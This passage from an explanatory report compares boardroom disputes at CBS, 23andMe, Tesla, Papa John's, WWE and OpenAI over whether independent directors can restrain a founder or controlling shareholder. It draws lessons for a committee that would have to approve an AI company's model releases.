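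The next day, CBS and the committee asked Delaware's Court of Chancery to stop Redstone from interfering before the board met on May 17. About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had used its votes to change CBS's bylaws. The new bylaw required 90% of the directors, or 13 of the 14, to approve any dividend, including one paid in shares. Three directors came from National Amusements, so the other 11 could not approve a dividend on their own.

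The judge, Andre Bouchard, refused the directors' request. He thought they had a plausible claim that Redstone had breached her duties, particularly because CBS had promised investors an independent board. But he didn't think the harm they feared would be irreparable, because a court could later strike down the bylaw, reinstate directors or deal with an unfair merger. He cited *Hollinger* as an example of such relief. He also relied on an earlier Delaware decision that let a controlling shareholder act first to protect its control.

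Bouchard recognized that this put directors in a difficult position. If they must warn a controlling shareholder of a plan to dilute its votes, and the shareholder may then block the plan, they can rarely carry it out. He said he could not resolve the problem on such an urgent request.

CBS (2018) emphasized the judge's view that the claim was plausible, while National Amusements said the ruling vindicated its right to protect its interests, according to StreamTV Insider. The board approved the share plan that evening, subject to court approval, but the parties settled in September before a trial. CBS dropped the plan, and several directors left. CBS and Viacom merged in December 2019. In 2023 a shareholder lawsuit over the merger settled for $167.5 million.

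Bouchard's reasoning might help an AI committee more than it helped CBS's directors. He could wait because a court can later undo a bylaw and compensate shareholders. A court can't recover a model's weights once people have downloaded them, so a committee seeking an urgent order would have a better argument that the harm was irreparable. The committee would still need to show that the founder had probably breached a duty or broken the company's own rules, and that the company itself would suffer.

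### 23andMe's directors resign

The genetic testing company 23andMe is the closest of these cases to a newly listed AI company, because it held sensitive data and its founder ran it. It went public in 2021 at a valuation of $3.1 billion by merging with a shell company that Virgin Group had formed, according to Axios' *23andMe independent board directors resign en masse* (2024). Anne Wojcicki, its co-founder and chief executive, had about 49% of the votes through shares with ten votes each. The other seven directors were independent.

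By the summer of 2024, 23andMe's shares had lost more than 95% of their value, and Wojcicki offered to buy those she didn't own for 40 cents each. A special committee of independent directors rejected the offer, which it could do because a merger needed the board's approval. The committee objected that she was offering no more than the market price, had no committed financing and had attached conditions, according to Quartz. It also asked her to withdraw any plan to oppose a sale to someone else, according to ASCP's *23andMe Rejects CEO’s Take-Private Offer* (2024).

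The committee could stop Wojcicki from buying the company cheaply, but it couldn't realistically sell to anyone else while she opposed a sale. All seven independent directors resigned on September 17, 2024. They wrote in their resignation letter (23andMe, 2024) that she had not produced a workable offer after months of discussion. They also disagreed with her about strategy, and because of her "concentrated voting power" they thought a long dispute would only hurt the company.

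The resignation of 23andMe's independent directors attracted a lot of attention but didn't force Wojcicki to change course. It left her in charge of a struggling company, which had no independent directors for about six weeks. Axon, by contrast, halted its drone plan when most of its ethics board resigned, perhaps because it depended on public trust and was trying to sell a controversial new product.

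Three new independent directors joined in October and formed another special committee. In February 2025, Wojcicki and the investment firm New Mountain Capital offered $2.53 a share. New Mountain withdrew eight days later, according to MedCity News (2025), and Wojcicki then offered 41 cents a share alone. The new committee unanimously rejected that too, according to 23andMe (2025). Her new offer was about 95% lower than her first, which had been for almost the same amount per share before 23andMe combined every 20 shares into one.

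The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and Wojcicki resigned as chief executive. Her votes no longer gave her a practical veto over a sale, because a bankruptcy judge had to approve the buyer. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million, but a nonprofit led by Wojcicki won with $305 million, according to My Central Oregon's *Court approves sale of 23andMe to nonprofit led by former CEO* (2025). The directors had never managed to make her outbid a competitor for the business.

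### What happened to 23andMe's data

The sale included genetic data from about 15 million customers. California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah argued that their privacy laws required 23andMe to get each customer's consent first, according to MedTech Dive. The judge called the sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it, OPB (2025) reported. An appeals court refused California's request to halt the sale, according to Paul, Weiss, 23andMe's law firm. The nonprofit promised to keep the company's privacy policies and add further data protections.

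A breach discovered in 2023 had already exposed information about 6.9 million 23andMe customers, and some of it appeared for sale online. In July 2026 the company's bankruptcy estate agreed to pay $18 million to settle with 42 state attorneys general, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont AG joins multistate genetic data breach settlement in 23andMe bankruptcy* (2026). In October California announced a separate $6 million settlement, which still needed court approval, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026).

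The breach at 23andMe happened while most of the directors were independent, so independence alone didn't protect customers. The special committees were there to evaluate offers for the company on behalf of shareholders. While the company was healthy, a data committee with approval power could have set terms for any transfer of genetic data. Bankruptcy would still have weakened that committee, since the judge also had to consider 23andMe's creditors.

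### Tesla's purchase of SolarCity

In Tesla's two best-known disputes, shareholders accused the directors of failing to oppose Musk, who was chief executive. The directors should have found it easier to refuse a founder, because Musk held only about 22% of the votes and every share carried one vote.

In 2016 Tesla agreed to buy SolarCity, a solar panel company, for about $2.6 billion in stock. Musk was SolarCity's chairman and largest shareholder, his cousins ran it, and several other Tesla directors had ties to it. Tesla's board put off his proposal twice that year before agreeing to it. The board didn't form a special committee, and Musk took part in the process despite his interest in both companies. Tesla's other shareholders then approved the purchase.

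Shareholders sued Musk and Tesla's other directors. The other directors settled for $60 million, which their insurers paid, while Musk went to trial and won. In *In re Tesla Motors* (2022), the Court of Chancery criticized his involvement but held that Tesla had paid a fair price. It praised one director, Robyn Denholm, as independent and effective in the negotiations. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2023.

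### Musk's 2018 pay award

In 2018 Tesla's board gave Musk stock options that could be worth about $56 billion if the company met ambitious targets. Most other shareholders who voted approved the award. A shareholder with nine shares challenged it, and in *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024) the Court of Chancery ordered Tesla to cancel it. The court held that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of the award and had not shown it was fair, as summarized in *Current Month (December 2025)* (O'Connell, 2025).

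The judge, Kathaleen McCormick, found that the directors who were supposed to negotiate with Musk were too close to him. The chair of the compensation committee had known him for 15 years. Another member had done business with him for about two decades and regularly vacationed with his family. Tesla's general counsel, who worked on the plan, had once been Musk's divorce lawyer. Tesla had told shareholders that the committee's members were independent, so McCormick gave the shareholders' vote little weight.

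She also doubted Denholm's independence, because she thought Denholm's pay as a director had compromised her when she helped to set Musk's pay. By then, Denholm had made about $280 million from selling some of the stock options that Tesla had paid her, and had called the money life-changing. A different judge had found Denholm independent in the SolarCity negotiations. The judges were considering different decisions, but their findings show how hard it is to predict whether a court will consider a well-paid director independent.

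On December 19, 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay award and gave the shareholder $1 in damages. According to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025), the court chose the narrowest of three possible grounds, holding that canceling the award was the wrong remedy, partly because that would have left Musk unpaid for his work. The justices said they had "varying views" on whether he and the directors had done anything wrong. By then the award was worth more than $100 billion, according to Katten's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*.

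The ruling left McCormick's findings about the directors in place without endorsing them. Lawyers had hoped it would clarify when a founder counts as a controlling shareholder, but Bell, Kristy and Grasso noted in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission* that many such questions remain open. Delaware's legislature has answered part of the question for new cases. Since March 2025, under section 144 of the corporation law, someone without a majority generally needs at least a third of the votes to count as controlling a company. A founder in Musk's position in 2018 would fall below that threshold.

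The special committees considering a merger of Tesla and SpaceX will again test directors' independence from Musk. On SpaceX's earnings call in October 2026, he said he couldn't take part in the talks because he was a "conflicted party", according to Occhino. SpaceX's committee can recommend against a deal, but its members know he elects the board.

### When directors prevailed

Independent directors of the pizza company Papa John's restrained its founder, John Schnatter, who owned about 30% of the stock, with one vote per share. In July 2018 he resigned as chairman after Forbes reported that he had used a racial slur on a conference call. He soon called his resignation a mistake. He was still on the board and was still the face of the brand.

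A special committee of independent directors ended Schnatter's role as spokesman and barred him from using an office at headquarters. The board then adopted a poison pill to stop him from buying control. He sued. In February 2019 the directors brought in the investment firm Starboard Value, which put in $200 million and whose chief executive became chairman. A month later, Schnatter agreed to leave the board and drop his lawsuits.

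The directors had an advantage because Schnatter couldn't remove them without other shareholders' support. The scandal was also hurting sales, so investors and many restaurant owners had reason to want him gone. A founder who wants to release an AI model that customers are eager to use would be much harder to isolate.

Directors at World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE) prevailed only briefly in a similar dispute. Vince McMahon, who had run the company for four decades, retired in July 2022 while a special committee investigated payments he had agreed to make to several women. In December, the board refused to let him return. But he still held about 81% of the votes, and in January 2023 he used written consents to remove three directors and put himself and two allies on the board. Two more directors resigned.

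*Hollinger* shows that directors can sometimes defeat a founder or owner who holds most of the votes. But Hollinger's directors needed a judge to find that Conrad Black had broken an agreement and acted disloyally, while McMahon could return without a court's help.

### What decided each dispute

| Dispute | Votes held by the founder or controller | Who prevailed | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
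| OpenAI, 2023 | None that could overrule the board | Altman | Staff and investors, backed by Microsoft's job offers |
| CBS, 2018 | 79.6% | Mostly National Amusements | Its votes, after a court declined to restrain it |
| 23andMe, 2024–2025 | About 49% | The directors on the early offers, then Wojcicki on the sale | The need for board approval, then money in a bankruptcy court |
| Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, 2016 | About 22% | Musk | The directors agreed, and a court found the price fair |
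| Musk's pay award, 2018 | About 22% | Musk | The directors agreed, and a higher court restored the award |
| Papa John's, 2018–2019 | About 30% | The directors | Schnatter's lack of a majority, and the harm to the business |
| WWE, 2022–2023 | About 81% | McMahon | His votes |

Shareholder votes decided the dispute at WWE, gave National Amusements an advantage at CBS, and allowed Wojcicki to prevent a sale to another buyer. But a founder doesn't need votes if employees and investors would follow the founder out of the company. Altman had no votes to use against the board and still prevailed in less than a week.

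AI companies may be especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure. Their most valuable employees can find work at a competitor almost immediately, and many hold stock that would lose value in a crisis. A stock market listing reduces one pressure that OpenAI's staff faced in 2023, because employees can usually sell their shares without waiting for a private deal. However, they would also see from the daily share price what a committee's refusal was costing them.

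Courts mattered most when they could stop a founder in time, as in *Hollinger*. At Tesla, by contrast, the final ruling on Musk's pay came more than seven years after the board approved it, and the shareholder who had won at trial received $1. No regulator decided any of the disputes in the table, and the states that tried to protect 23andMe's customers couldn't stop the sale. Regulators had more success when they set terms in advance, as the FTC did for Facebook's privacy committee.

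Directors also did better when they only had to withhold consent. 23andMe's two committees could reject Wojcicki's offers by voting no, and neither offer went through. OpenAI's directors, however, had to replace a chief executive and keep the company running without him, and CBS's directors had to carry out a complicated share plan before Redstone could respond. Approval power would make an AI committee's position more like that of 23andMe's committees, because a release would wait until the committee approved it. The founder might still try to replace the members, as McMahon did, or wear them down until they resigned.
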